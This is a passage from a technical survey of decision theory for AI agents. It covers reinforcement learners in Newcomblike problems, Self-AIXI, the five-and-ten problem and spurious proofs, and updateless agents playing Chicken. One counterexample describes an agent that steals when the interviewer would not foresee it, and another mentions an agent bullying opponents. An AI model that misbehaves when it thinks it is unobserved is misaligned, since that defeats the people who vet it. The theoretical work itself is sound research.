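Even where the mathematics works, a causal theorist may not accept the beliefs it assumes. An agent can reasonably wonder whether it is a detailed simulation with the same experiences. But many predictors could work from a questionnaire or a brain scan, and Theodora is another person making up her own mind. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with anything it believes will act exactly as it does, because only functional or behavioural properties should matter. A two-boxer who knows she is standing in front of the boxes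 can reject this substantial claim about what an agent is without making a mistake about causation.

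## Agents that learn from their own behaviour

The agents considered so far know the payoffs and how others respond to them, and work out a policy from those facts. A learning agent may know neither. In value-based reinforcement learning, an agent keeps an estimate of the reward that each action brings. After each action, it moves that action's estimate towards the reward it received, and it comes to prefer the actions with the highest estimates. It also explores by sometimes trying actions that currently look worse. The agent observes its own behaviour, since its estimates are based on the results of its past actions, but it doesn't need to predict its next choice or have a theory of why some actions bring more reward than others.

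### Rewards that depend on the policy

In a Markov decision process, the usual model for such learners, the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the action. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, let them depend on the agent's policy p as well. Their "Newcomblike decision process" has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and three further parts:

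- T(s, a, p) gives the probability of each next state when the agent takes action a in state s and its policy is p.
- R(s, a, s′, p) gives the reward for that step, where s′ is the next state. The reward may be random.
- γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, is the discount applied to reward for each step of delay.

The motivating example is a self-driving car that chooses at random each morning between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same way on both, and careful driving probably looks better because it prevents accidents. But if a company then makes every car careful, people learn that they can cut in front of these cars, and journeys take much longer. The company needed to know the value of always driving carefully, but the experiment only compared the two actions under a mixed policy.

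Newcomb's problem becomes a bandit, a process with a single state. In Bell and colleagues' version, the agent one-boxes with probability p, the opaque box holds 10 with the same probability, and taking both boxes adds 5. The expected payoff is therefore 10p for one-boxing, 10p + 5 for two-boxing, and 5 + 5p for the policy as a whole.

| Chance of one-boxing | Average from one-boxing | Average from two-boxing | Average overall |
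|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |

An agent that starts in the top row finds that two-boxing gives 5 more reward than one-boxing, so it two-boxes more often. The predictor then fills the box less often, which lowers the agent's reward estimates for both actions but leaves the gap between them at 5. The agent keeps moving down the table, and its average reward falls towards 5, although each change looked like an improvement.

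If the predictor foresaw the act itself with 99% accuracy, one-boxing would average 9.9 and two-boxing 5.1, and the same agent would learn to one-box. Bell and colleagues note that this version is an ordinary Markov decision process. They consider a predictor that reads the policy more realistic for AI, because a program can act pseudo-randomly while its source code reveals the probabilities. With a policy-reading predictor, the learner ends up two-boxing, even though it averages its rewards separately for each act, much as an evidentialist would. Demski's argument about agents that know their own mixed policy explains this result. Under a fixed policy, the outcome of a random draw is no evidence about the box.

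### Why a settled policy must be ratifiable

Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner's policy converges, the policy it converges to is ratifiable in every state that the agent visits infinitely often. They assume that the learner is greedy in the limit, so that its chance of taking an action with a clearly inferior estimate goes to zero. They also assume that if the policy settles, the estimates approach the true values of the actions under that policy. The proof is short:

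1. Suppose that the policy settles on p. The estimates then approach the true values of the actions when others respond to p.
2. Suppose that some action is worse than the best one by an amount d. Eventually its estimate is at least d/2 below the highest estimate.
3. Because the learner is greedy in the limit, its chance of taking that action goes to zero.
4. So p gives a positive probability only to actions that are best when others respond to p, which makes p ratifiable.

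The assumption about accurate estimates holds for Q-learning and two other standard algorithms if T and R change continuously with the policy and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The agent must also reduce its learning rate, the fraction of the way each update moves an estimate toward its new target. The learning rates must add up to infinity, so that the agent can overcome any early error, but their squares must have a finite sum, so that random noise dies away. Simple averaging, where the nth reward moves the estimate 1/n of the way toward that reward, meets both requirements.

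An agent that stops exploring faces a weaker constraint. The actions it still uses must be equally good, but it may be wrong about the value of those it has abandoned. Every pure policy satisfies this constraint, including one-boxing. A learner that stopped two-boxing after a few unlucky trials could collect 10 indefinitely.

Ratifiable policies can be much worse than the optimum. In one of Bell and colleagues' examples, the first of two actions always gives a reward 1 higher than the second, but both rewards are reduced by 100(p − ½)², where p is the chance of taking the first. The best policy is p = 0.505, with an average reward of about 0.5. A learner that keeps exploring finds that the first action gives a higher reward and moves towards p = 1, the only ratifiable policy, where its reward is −24.

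### Learners that never settle

By Kakutani's theorem, a ratifiable policy exists whenever T and R are continuous in the policy. Whether an agent reaches one by learning depends partly on how it turns estimates into choices. An ε-greedy agent takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it tries something else. A softmax agent gives each action a probability proportional to exp(estimate/temperature), so it favours the action with the highest estimate more strongly as the temperature falls.

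Bell and colleagues use a version of Death in Damascus where surviving gives a reward of 10 in either city, and meeting Death gives 0 in Damascus but 5 in Aleppo. Let p be the agent's chance of going to Aleppo, and suppose that Death goes there with the same probability. The expected reward is 10p for going to Damascus and 10 − 5p for going to Aleppo. These are equal at p = 2/3, which is the only ratifiable policy and also the best one, with an average reward of about 6.7.

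An ε-greedy agent whose exploration fades can't settle on this mix, because one city is always its favourite. Suppose it usually goes to Aleppo, where Death is waiting and it gets 5. It occasionally tries Damascus, where Death is absent and it gets 10. Eventually its average for Damascus rises above 5, so Damascus becomes its favourite and Death waits there instead. The agent then gets 0 until that average drops below 5 and it returns to Aleppo. About one bad visit cancels each good one, so the agent favours Damascus for a smaller share of its time as exploration becomes rarer. The policy keeps switching, but the agent spends nearly all its time in Aleppo and averages about 5.

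This fits Bell and colleagues' results on action frequencies in problems with one state. If the frequencies settle, every action that keeps a lasting share of the agent's choices must yield the same payoff when others are certain the agent will choose it. Here Damascus yields 0 and Aleppo 5, so only one of them can keep a share. If several actions keep a share, each must have an alternative that looks at least as good while the agent favours that action. Otherwise, the agent would eventually stay with that action permanently.

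An agent can also choose each option with the right frequency while following a poor policy. If meeting Death gives a reward of 0 in both cities, an ε-greedy agent that averages its rewards goes to each city half the time, as the ratifiable mix requires. But Death responds to the agent's current policy, which is nearly pure in every round. With 1% exploration, the agent averages 0.2 per round, whereas tossing a fair coin each time would average 5.

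A softmax agent can learn to mix. To go to Aleppo twice as often as to Damascus, its estimate for Aleppo must be higher by 0.69 times the temperature, a gap that vanishes as the temperature falls. Bell and colleagues simulated the version with the optimum at 2/3, setting the temperature in round n to n^(−c). They ran 20,000 trials for each of a range of values of c, and 510,000 for each value on a finer grid between 0.5 and 0.55. A trial counted as a success if the estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 rounds, since an agent that always goes there would have an estimate near 5. The agent reliably found the mix when the temperature fell slowly enough, and the plot of success rate against c had a sharp bend at c = 0.5. Random error in an average of n rewards shrinks in proportion to n^(−0.5), so an agent whose temperature falls faster than that may settle on one city because of random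 error in its estimates.

Lowering a softmax agent's temperature slowly to zero does not always make its policy converge. Bell and colleagues construct a "Repellor Problem" with three actions, where the only ratifiable policy is to choose each with equal probability. Near that policy, each action earns a bonus that rises steeply with its own probability. If the agent's probabilities are 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32, for example, the actions are worth about 2.03, 1.84 and 1.88, so the agent moves further towards the first. If any probability falls below 1/4, the bonus disappears and each action is worth only the probability of the next one in a cycle, so the agent keeps moving towards the action that comes before its most likely one. They prove that a softmax agent whose temperature falls to zero almost surely never converges on this problem, provided that it keeps exploring and uses the same learning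 rate for every action.

They suspect the same of rock-paper-scissors where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, played against an opponent who copies the agent's probabilities. Their evidence is ten runs. The agent did not settle in the five softmax runs, and in the five ε-greedy runs with 1% exploration it swung between moves for longer and longer periods. They could not prove either failure. Skyrms's deliberator has similar trouble when it adjusts too quickly, but it knows how others respond, whereas the learner has only its past rewards, many of which it earned under policies it no longer follows.

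### Learning the value of a whole policy

Another kind of learner keeps a separate payoff estimate for each policy. In the Newcomb bandit, it could try eleven policies, with the probability p of one-boxing set to 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Its average payoff for each policy would approach 5 + 5p, so it would settle on always one-boxing and earn 10. Bell and colleagues cite earlier studies showing that such learners generally converge to the best of the policies they consider. This learner needs to know which policy it is trying, but it doesn't need to predict its acts or solve for a fixed point.

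The drawback, as with UDT1.1, is a much longer search. Eleven settings in each of ten states give about 26 billion policies, and this agent has to follow each one long enough for others to respond to it. For a fleet of cars, that could take months per policy. Bell and colleagues mention that the agent could instead learn a function that estimates any policy's reward from a description of the policy, but they are unsure how practical this is.

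Machine-learning researchers have arrived at the same two standards through "performative" reinforcement learning, which Mandal and colleagues introduced in 2023 to study settings where deploying a policy changes the environment. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) calls a policy performatively stable if it is optimal in the environment that results from its own deployment, which is the same condition as ratifiability. The standard way to find such a policy is to deploy one, retrain on what happens and repeat. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that all the existing methods of this kind aim at a stable policy that is suboptimal. It aims for the policy with the highest value in the environment that the policy itself produces, which is analogous to maximising V(p, p).

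### The infra-Bayesian agent

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* describes a working agent that scores whole policies. In infra-Bayesianism, an agent may regard several hypotheses as possible without giving them probabilities, and it judges a policy by the worst of them. At each step, this agent calculates the worst-case expected reward of every policy on a grid, picks the best policy and draws an action from it. When an observation rules out some possibilities, the agent keeps their expected value as a constant in its calculations. This helps keep its later choices consistent with the plan it would have made at the start. An updateless agent continues to count branches it knows it is not in for the same reason.

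The Newcomb test puts 10 in the opaque box if the predictor expects one-boxing, and 1 in the visible box. For a predictor of accuracy α,

V(p, p) = 10[p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + 1 − p.

The slope is 20α − 11, so the threshold for one-boxing is α = 0.55, where every policy is worth 5.5. In results averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the best policy and earned the corresponding reward. The paper reports that the same approach finds the best policy in both versions of the Damascus problem and in a coordination game.

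In the Newcomb test, the programmers gave the agent the whole payoff table and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and there was no unknown for a worst-case rule to guard against. The result confirms that a program will one-box when it should if it calculates V(p, p) for each policy p on a grid and picks the policy with the highest value. No one has tested whether the agent could discover from its rewards that somebody is predicting it.

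The agent does learn in a different experiment, which has no predictor. One of two slot machines pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In "risky" worlds, the machine that pays more often also occasionally takes 1,000 from the agent. A Bayesian agent starts with a probability that its world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent assigns no such probability and prepares for the worse case. Regret is the reward lost compared with the best policy for the actual world.

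| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Caution protects the agent from a badly mistaken prior, but it lowers the agent's reward when the world is usually safe. In risky worlds, a Bayesian with the right prior does as well as the cautious agent. None of this is relevant to policy-dependence, because the machines' payouts don't depend on the player's policy.

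### Self-AIXI

The learners above have no explicit forecast of their own behaviour. Self-AIXI is built around one. It is a variant of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, which considers every computable environment, gives more initial weight to simpler ones, updates on its experience and plans through all possible futures. No computer could run AIXI exactly. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, replace its planning with self-prediction. Self-AIXI has beliefs about its environment and, separately, about which policy it is following. At each step it does the following:

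1. For each available action, it estimates its future reward if it takes that action now and afterwards behaves as it predicts it will.
2. It takes the action with the highest estimate.
3. It updates its beliefs about its policy on the action it took, and its beliefs about the environment on what it then observed.

Self-AIXI optimises only its present action. But it learns to predict its own behaviour from past actions that it improved in this way, so its predictions come to include the improvements.

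Suppose an agent can take a reward of 6, or open a door and then either collect 10 or leave with nothing. It thinks it is equally likely to be following a bold policy, which opens the door 90% of the time and then collects, or a timid one, which opens it 10% of the time and then leaves. Given these beliefs, opening the door is worth 5, so the agent should take the 6. But if it treats opening the door as evidence about which policy it is following, it will be 90% sure that it is bold, and opening is worth 9. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, found that one of Catt and colleagues' formulas leaves out this update, which would make Self-AIXI "a kind of one-step causal decision theorist". They think the evidential version is probably the intended one.

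Catt and colleagues prove that the expected gap in value between Self-AIXI's policy and AIXI's shrinks to zero as Self-AIXI gains experience. They assume that the true environment and Self-AIXI's own policy are among those the agent considers, and that its behaviour is "sensible off-policy". Roughly, this last condition means that departing from its usual behaviour does not lead the agent to situations where it expects to act much further from the optimum than usual.

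The door example shows why the proof needs such a condition. If the agent starts only 10% sure that it is bold, counting the act of opening as evidence raises this to 50%, so opening is worth 5. The agent takes the 6 instead, which lowers its probability of being bold to about 1%. It may face the same door every day and never learn that it would have collected the 10 once inside. As in UDT1's coordination traps, the agent misses a better plan because it is pessimistic about its own later behaviour.

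Catt and colleagues conjecture that the condition holds except in some exotic cases. Wyeth and colleagues call it slightly unnatural and say that nobody has shown that it holds for any combination of policies and environments. They do construct a class of policies that contains Self-AIXI's own, which fills another gap.

Catt and colleagues also added a self-model to an approximation of AIXI and compared the agents with and without it in five small games, with one run of 10,000 steps in each. The self-model raised the final average reward from −1.0 to 1.08 in a maze, from −0.29 to 0.5 in a game about a hidden tiger and from 0 to 0.24 on a small grid. It made no significant difference in simplified poker or rock-paper-scissors. Single runs are weak evidence, and both agents still used a tree search, so the tests show at most that self-prediction can make planning more efficient.

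In the theory, an environment gives probabilities for the next observation and reward based on the history and the latest action. The agent's policy is not an input, so the definition excludes a predictor that reads the agent's current action probabilities but allows one that relies on the agent's past actions. If the opaque box holds 10 today only if the agent one-boxed yesterday, two-boxing gains 5 now and loses 10 tomorrow. Any agent with a discount factor γ above ½ then has an ordinary causal reason to one-box.

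A predictor's responses to one particular policy can also count as a fixed environment. But AIXI would look for the best reply in that environment, so an agent that matched AIXI's performance would still take both boxes. Self-prediction doesn't change this, because Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. It treats its actions as evidence about what it will do later, but never about what a predictor or a twin has done.

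*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) removes this separation. Its agents have a single set of beliefs about "universes", each of which generates both the agent's actions and its observations. For example, an agent in a twin prisoner's dilemma might give equal weight to a universe where it and its twin each cooperate 99% of the time and one where each defects 99% of the time, with independent slips. It would then expect the twin to cooperate with a probability of about 98% if it cooperates and about 2% if it defects, so it cooperates. This reasoning relies on the agent's uncertainty about itself. If experience made it certain that it was in the cooperative universe, it would defect, like Demski's evidential agent that knows its own policy.

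## Reasoning about one's own output: the five-and-ten problem

UDT1.1 scores each policy on its list by supposing that the algorithm implements that policy. The agent will implement only one, so every other supposition is false. We can usually reason about false suppositions, such as a coin having landed the other way. But the output of a program that uses no randomness is a mathematical fact, like 7 × 8 = 56, so supposing a different output means supposing a mathematical falsehood. A claim about what would follow from that falsehood is a logical counterfactual, and there is no generally accepted account of when such a claim is correct.

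### Why the agent cannot simply try each policy

In Newcomb's problem and Damascus, the payoffs were given as a function V(q, p), so anyone can compare policies by evaluating the function for each one. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that whoever writes down such a function has already solved most of the problem by separating the agent from the rest of the world and leaving the agent's policy as a variable. An agent inside the world has at best a description of the whole world, including itself.

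Suppose a short program describes Newcomb's problem. It calls a subroutine, agent(), to decide whether to fill the opaque box, calls it again to determine which boxes the agent takes, and returns the payoff. The program has no inputs, so it can only return one number. *Controlling Constant Programs* observes that an agent using UDT has to control programs of this type, which have no explicit parameter for its choice.

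The agent could make such a place by cutting out both calls to agent(), inserting "one-box", running the program, and then doing the same with "two-box". This gives the right payoffs, $1,000,000 and $1,000, but only if the agent finds both calls. If the predictor uses a copy of the agent written in another programming language, and the agent replaces only its own call, the prediction stays fixed and the agent takes both boxes, as under CDT. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) adds cases where the dependence is harder to locate, such as an opponent who matches the agent's action only 80% of the time, or a program that never refers to the agent but still correlates with it.

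The agent can instead leave the world program intact and reason from the supposition "agent() returns one-box". If the predictor's copy provably returns the same output, a proof search can find this, so nobody has to mark the copy in advance. But the agent is then reasoning about its own program and may work out what that program will do. If it becomes certain that it won't take an act, any probability conditional on that act is 0/0, and EDT again cannot evaluate the act.

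### A proof that $10 is worth nothing

The five-and-ten problem shows that reasoning with proofs can go wrong even when the choice is trivial. An agent may take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. The universe program pays it whatever it takes. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the agent has the source code of both programs and does the following:

1. It spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10.
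2. If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes $5.
3. Otherwise it takes $10.

If the search is long enough, the agent always takes $5, even though this procedure looks safe. Two facts about logic explain why. The first is that "if A then B" in formal logic is false only when A is true and B is false. So when A is false, the statement is true whether or not B is true, and logicians call it vacuously true.

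The second is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. The agent's proofs use a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can also express claims about its own proofs. Löb's theorem says that whenever such a system proves "if P has a proof, then P is true" for some statement P, it also proves P.

Let P be the statement "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets nothing". The argument then runs:

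1. Suppose that P has a proof.
2. The agent's search finds it. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes $5. (If the search first finds some other proof that favours $5, the result is the same.)
3. The universe pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take $10, so the second half of P is vacuously true.
5. So if P has a proof, P is true. Steps 1 to 4 use only simple facts about two short programs, so the formal system can prove this as well.
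6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes $5.

P is true and its proof is valid. The agent makes the second half of P true by acting on P. Demski and Garrabrant call this a "spurious proof". Thinking for longer does not help, since the agent would only confirm that the proof is valid. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing that such proofs threaten UDT. It describes an agent that accepts any valid proof it receives about which act is best, so a malicious program can mislead the agent by finding a spurious proof and giving it to the agent.

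Like the agent that takes $5, the absent-minded driver who always takes the first exit has only true beliefs but gets a poor payoff. His policy is ratifiable, but taking $5 is not, because nobody in the five-and-ten problem responds to a prediction and $10 is worth $5 more whatever the agent expects to do. The agent that takes $5 has estimated V incorrectly, and neither standard of choice can correct that error.

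People have no trouble taking the $10. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that someone who knows she will take it might have odd beliefs about the alternative, such as that she would have to be blind to take the $5. These beliefs are harmless because they concern the worse option, but a formal agent can end up with equally odd beliefs about the better one.

### Uncertainty and exploration

Real hardware can fail, so perhaps no agent should be certain about its own output. A little uncertainty ensures that probabilities conditional on each action are defined, but they may still not be sensible. Suppose a robot almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It reasons that if it goes right, it is probably damaged and likely to do badly in other ways, so it goes left even if the right path is better. Uncertainty about which problem the agent faces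 does not help either. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent that is 95% sure it is in the five-and-ten problem can still make the usual mistake when reasoning about that case.

A designer can instead force the agent to try each act occasionally, at moments it cannot predict. An agent that meets the five-and-ten problem often enough will then learn that taking $10 pays $10. Learning agents explore in this way, and the method works when an act has the same consequences whether or not others expect it.

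In Demski and Garrabrant's counterexample, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. If the agent steals only as a rare random experiment, the interviewer may not foresee the theft or may not think a single lapse worth punishing, so stealing looks like the better choice. But if the agent stole habitually, it would not get the job. The experiment measures V(q, p), the value of stealing (q) when the interviewer foresaw a mostly honest policy (p), but an updateless agent needs V(q, q), the value of stealing when the interviewer foresaw stealing.

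### Going by the highest payoff

Other repairs keep the proofs but change how the agent uses them. In the simple universe, an agent that tries short proofs first would find the two genuine ones quickly and take $10. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer in a more complicated universe, because they don't involve computing what the universe does. The agent may therefore find a spurious proof there before the genuine ones.

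In 2010, the programmer Vladimir Slepnev described a sturdier agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. It searches all proofs up to a fixed length for ones that establish a statement of the form "if agent() returns a, then world() returns u". It then returns the a paired with the highest u.

In the five-and-ten problem, the universe's code gives short proofs that taking $5 pays $5 and that taking $10 pays $10. The agent chooses the action with the highest proved payoff, so a spurious proof that taking $10 pays nothing would do no harm. A spurious proof that taking $5 pays $1,000 would mislead the agent, but no such proof can exist if the formal system is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. The agent would act on the proof, take $5 and receive $5, which would make the proved statement false. In general, the agent's choice makes the "if" part of the statement it acts on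 true, so the "then" part must be true as well. The agent therefore gets at least as much as the payoff in any genuine proof.

The guarantee covers only the act that the agent takes. A commenter on the post points out that the proved statement about a rejected act may say nothing meaningful about what that act would have led to. This becomes a serious problem if the agent uses probabilities instead of proofs. Suppose the first act pays 1,000 and the second pays 5, and the agent's estimator gives 99% probability to each of these statements:

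- If the agent takes the first act, it gets 1.
- If the agent takes the second act, it gets 5.

The agent takes the second act, and both statements are true, the first vacuously. Scoring the estimator on how much probability it gives to false statements would reveal no fault. UDT's "mathematical intuition", the subroutine that estimates what would follow from each policy, could therefore score perfectly by this measure and still lead the agent to a terrible choice.

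The limit on proof length is another weakness. If it is too low, the agent misses the genuine proofs. Slepnev later called the limit a "magic constant", because nothing in the universe program determines what it should be.

An agent without a limit needs some other rule for when to stop. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, studies one that can ask an oracle, an imaginary device, whether any given statement has a proof. For each act, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and keeps the first one for which "if I do this, I get that payoff" has a proof. It knows the order in which it searches, and this knowledge turns out to be dangerous. Applied to the five-and-ten problem, his theorem gives these results:

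| First payoff tried for $5 | First payoff tried for $10 | What the agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $0 | $5 |
| $10 | $0 | $5 |
| $5 | $10 | $10 |
| $10 | $10 | $10 |

In the top row, a proof that the agent does not take $10 would make every statement about taking $10 provable, so the agent would record $0 for that act, record $5 for the other, and take the $5. So if there is a proof that the agent does not take $10, it does not take $10, and by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. The third row gives the right answer only because the order happens to match the true payoffs. Benson-Tilsen proves that beginning with the highest possible payoff for every act is always safe for an agent of this type that starts out knowing only the available acts and the possible payoffs.

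Soares and Fallenstein's proof-based version of UDT goes through the outcomes from best to worst and returns the first policy that provably leads to the outcome being considered. This works when the agent evaluates its own options, because the agent would take any act it could prove it won't take, so no such proof can exist. It does not work for evaluating another agent's options. Suppose a program always outputs "Low", for a payoff of 1, when "Medium" would yield 2 and "High" would yield 3. It is easy to prove that this program does not output "Medium", so "if it outputs Medium, the payoff is 3" is vacuously true and provable. The search may then pick "Medium" as the program's best policy. The method's success with the agent's own options therefore does not come from a correct theory of logical counterfactuals.

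### Acting against any proof of one's own choice

Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) makes this protection explicit, with a rule that Benson-Tilsen credits to Vladimir Nesov. The agent has an oracle that can tell it whether any statement has a proof in its formal system. It proceeds as follows:

1. If there is a proof that the agent does not take some act, it takes that act immediately.
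2. Otherwise, for each act, it finds a payoff that provably follows from taking the act.
3. It takes the act with the highest payoff.

Nesov and Slepnev call the first step "playing chicken with the universe". Suppose there were a proof that taking $10 pays nothing. The universe's code also gives a proof that it pays $10. Both can be true only if the agent does not take the $10, so the proof system would prove that the agent does not take it. By step 1, the agent would then take the $10, and the system would have proved a falsehood. A sound system therefore contains no proof that taking $10 pays nothing, and the agent finds only the genuine payoffs. By the same argument, the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, where the payoffs of both acts follow from the world program without any inspection of the agent.

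The agent's choice is not random, and someone who reasons in a stronger formal system than the agent's can prove that it takes the $10. The agent cannot prove this itself, because it would then have proved that it does not take the $5, and its safeguard would make it take the $5. It also cannot prove that the safeguard works, since that argument assumes that its formal system is sound.

Benson-Tilsen is uneasy about an agent "deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge". He also doubts that the rule is stable, since nobody has shown that the agent would keep it if it could edit its own code. The oracle answers questions that no computer program could answer in general. If some act has no provable payoff, step 2 fails and the agent has no decision to make. Slepnev excludes such universes as "unfair", but they include many games between agents with different payoffs.

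The rule also doesn't remove every misleading conditional. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a universe with two possible acts. The first yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not, and the second yields 5. Almost all mathematicians believe that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so the first act should yield 10. The agent takes the first act only if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that the act yields 10.

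If such a proof existed, arithmetic could also prove that the agent takes the first act and receives 10, and therefore that arithmetic is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so no such proof exists and the agent takes the second act. Arithmetic can reproduce this reasoning, so it proves that if the agent takes the first act, then arithmetic is inconsistent and the payoff is 0.

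Scott Garrabrant had conjectured that proof lengths could separate genuine counterfactuals from spurious ones. A spurious conditional would be recognizable because the easiest way to prove it is to prove that its "if" part is false. That test fails here because arithmetic proves the misleading conditional but cannot prove that the agent avoids the first act, which would amount to proving arithmetic's own consistency. Playing chicken does not help either, because that rule responds only to a proof that the agent avoids an act. An agent that follows it in this universe, checking the first act first, also gets only 5.

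### Conditional oracles

Jessica Taylor, a researcher on the theory of AI agents, uses a "conditional oracle" instead of proofs or logical counterfactuals. Her agent follows EDT. In the five-and-ten problem, with taking $10 counted as winning and taking $5 as losing, the agent uses the oracle to compare its chance of winning given each action, then takes the action with the higher chance.

The oracle answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. This is circular, because the oracle's answer determines what the agent does, which in turn determines which answer is right. Taylor therefore lets the answers be random. She looks for a probability distribution over complete tables of answers that is "reflective", meaning that its answers are accurate when programs act on answers drawn from it.

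An oracle can be accurate and still keep the agent taking $5. If the oracle always favours $5, the agent never takes $10, so the probability of winning given that it takes $10 is 0/0, and any value the oracle gives for it counts as accurate. Taylor noticed that this situation is extremely fragile, because if the agent had even a one-in-a-million chance of taking $10, the probability of winning given that it did so would be exactly 1, compared with 0 for taking $5.

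She builds this observation into the definition. A distribution is "fully mixed" if it gives every possible table of answers positive probability, so the agent sometimes takes each act and all the conditional probabilities are defined. For any other distribution, the answers must be limits of the accurate answers for fully mixed distributions that converge to it, or mixtures of such limits. For every fully mixed distribution near "always $5", the accurate answer is "$10 is better", so "always $5" is no longer reflective. Taylor proves that under any reflective distribution, the agent takes the $10 with certainty.

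She uses Kakutani's theorem to prove that a reflective distribution exists, as Halpern did for ratifiable policies. Her rule assigns to each distribution the set of distributions that answer correctly about it, and a reflective distribution is a fixed point of this rule. Including the limits gives the rule a closed graph, and including the mixtures makes each set convex, as the theorem requires. The fixed point is part of the oracle's definition, so the agent doesn't have to find it while deliberating. The agent makes only a single comparison, which is reliable because the oracle's answers are already in equilibrium with everything the agent does in response to them.

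With more than two acts, the repair can fail. Taylor splits such a choice into stages, each with its own two-way decision. Suppose the first stage can either accept 0 or pass control to the second, which chooses between ½ and 1. The agent should pass and then choose 1, but in another reflective distribution the second stage always chooses ½. In the nearby fully mixed distributions, the second stage chooses 1 only in very rare cases, and the first stage might accept 0 in 60% of them. Given that the second stage chooses 1, the expected payoff is then 0.4, which is worse than ½. As in the cosmic ray example, the agent judges an act by the unusual circumstances in which it would take it, so the correlation between choosing 1 and accepting 0 remains a reason to choose ½ even in the limit, where the first stage never accepts 0.

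### What the agent must not know

Work from 2025 has not removed these difficulties. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that could estimate the probability of an event assuming its own answer has no influence, for example because someone deletes the answer immediately. This would prevent self-fulfilling forecasts. But the paper warns that if the assumption contradicts the system's training data, the conditional probability is undefined and any answer could appear valid. It suggests having a second copy of the system check whether revealing the answer would do harm, but this does not make the answer any more meaningful.

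The agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe can condition on any act to which they still assign nonzero probability. An agent that had completely worked out its choice would assign zero probability to every other act, so conditioning on one of those acts would again give 0/0.

How much self-knowledge UDT needs therefore depends on where its scores come from. If a programmer supplies V(p, p) for every policy, as in the infra-Bayesian agent's Newcomb test, the agent can choose the best policy without observing or predicting itself. But if the agent has to derive the scores from a description of a world that contains its own program, its designer must either prevent it from learning its choice too early or define what it should believe about acts it will never take. Searching from the highest payoff down and playing chicken both prevent the agent from learning its choice too early, while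 conditional oracles define its beliefs about acts it won't take. Without such measures, an agent can go wrong even if it never observes its own behaviour, as the one in the five-and-ten problem did by reading its own code.

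## Where a fixed point returns: other reasoners, limited thinking and self-fulfilling beliefs

An updateless agent that knows how the world responds to each of its policies needs to evaluate each policy only once. This is harder when the world includes another updateless agent, because that agent's response depends on a policy it has yet to choose, and it may be choosing by predicting the first agent.

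### Two updateless agents play Chicken

In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The table gives one driver's payoffs. The other's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0 | −1 |
| Go straight | 1 | −10 |

If the other driver is an exact copy, UDT1.1 copes well. When both go straight with probability s and toss separate coins, each averages −10s², because the chance of winning 1 equals the chance of losing 1. The best policy is s = 0, so both swerve. (This policy is not ratifiable, since a driver who expects the other to swerve would gain 1 by going straight.)

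Suppose the other driver runs a different program, which predicts this driver's policy and makes the best reply to it. The other driver will swerve if this driver's policy is to go straight, which is worth 1 to this driver, and will go straight if the policy is to swerve, which is worth −1. The updateless driver therefore goes straight. Demski (2019) notes in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* that an updateless agent can bully opponents that only reply to its policy. But if both drivers are updateless and each expects the other to make the best reply to its policy, both go straight, crash and lose 10 each.

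The drivers can crash even if they see the danger. Suppose one driver thinks the other will go straight whatever happens, with probability c, and will otherwise make the best reply to the first driver's choice. Going straight is then worth (1 − c) − 10c = 1 − 11c to the first driver, while swerving is worth −1 either way. Going straight is better if c is below 2/11, or about 18%. Two drivers who both put c at 10% will both go straight. If they realise that they reason alike, each will become nearly certain that the other is going straight, and so decide to swerve. But if each foresees that the other will swerve, going straight looks better again, just as fleeing and staying each looked better in turn to the man in Damascus.

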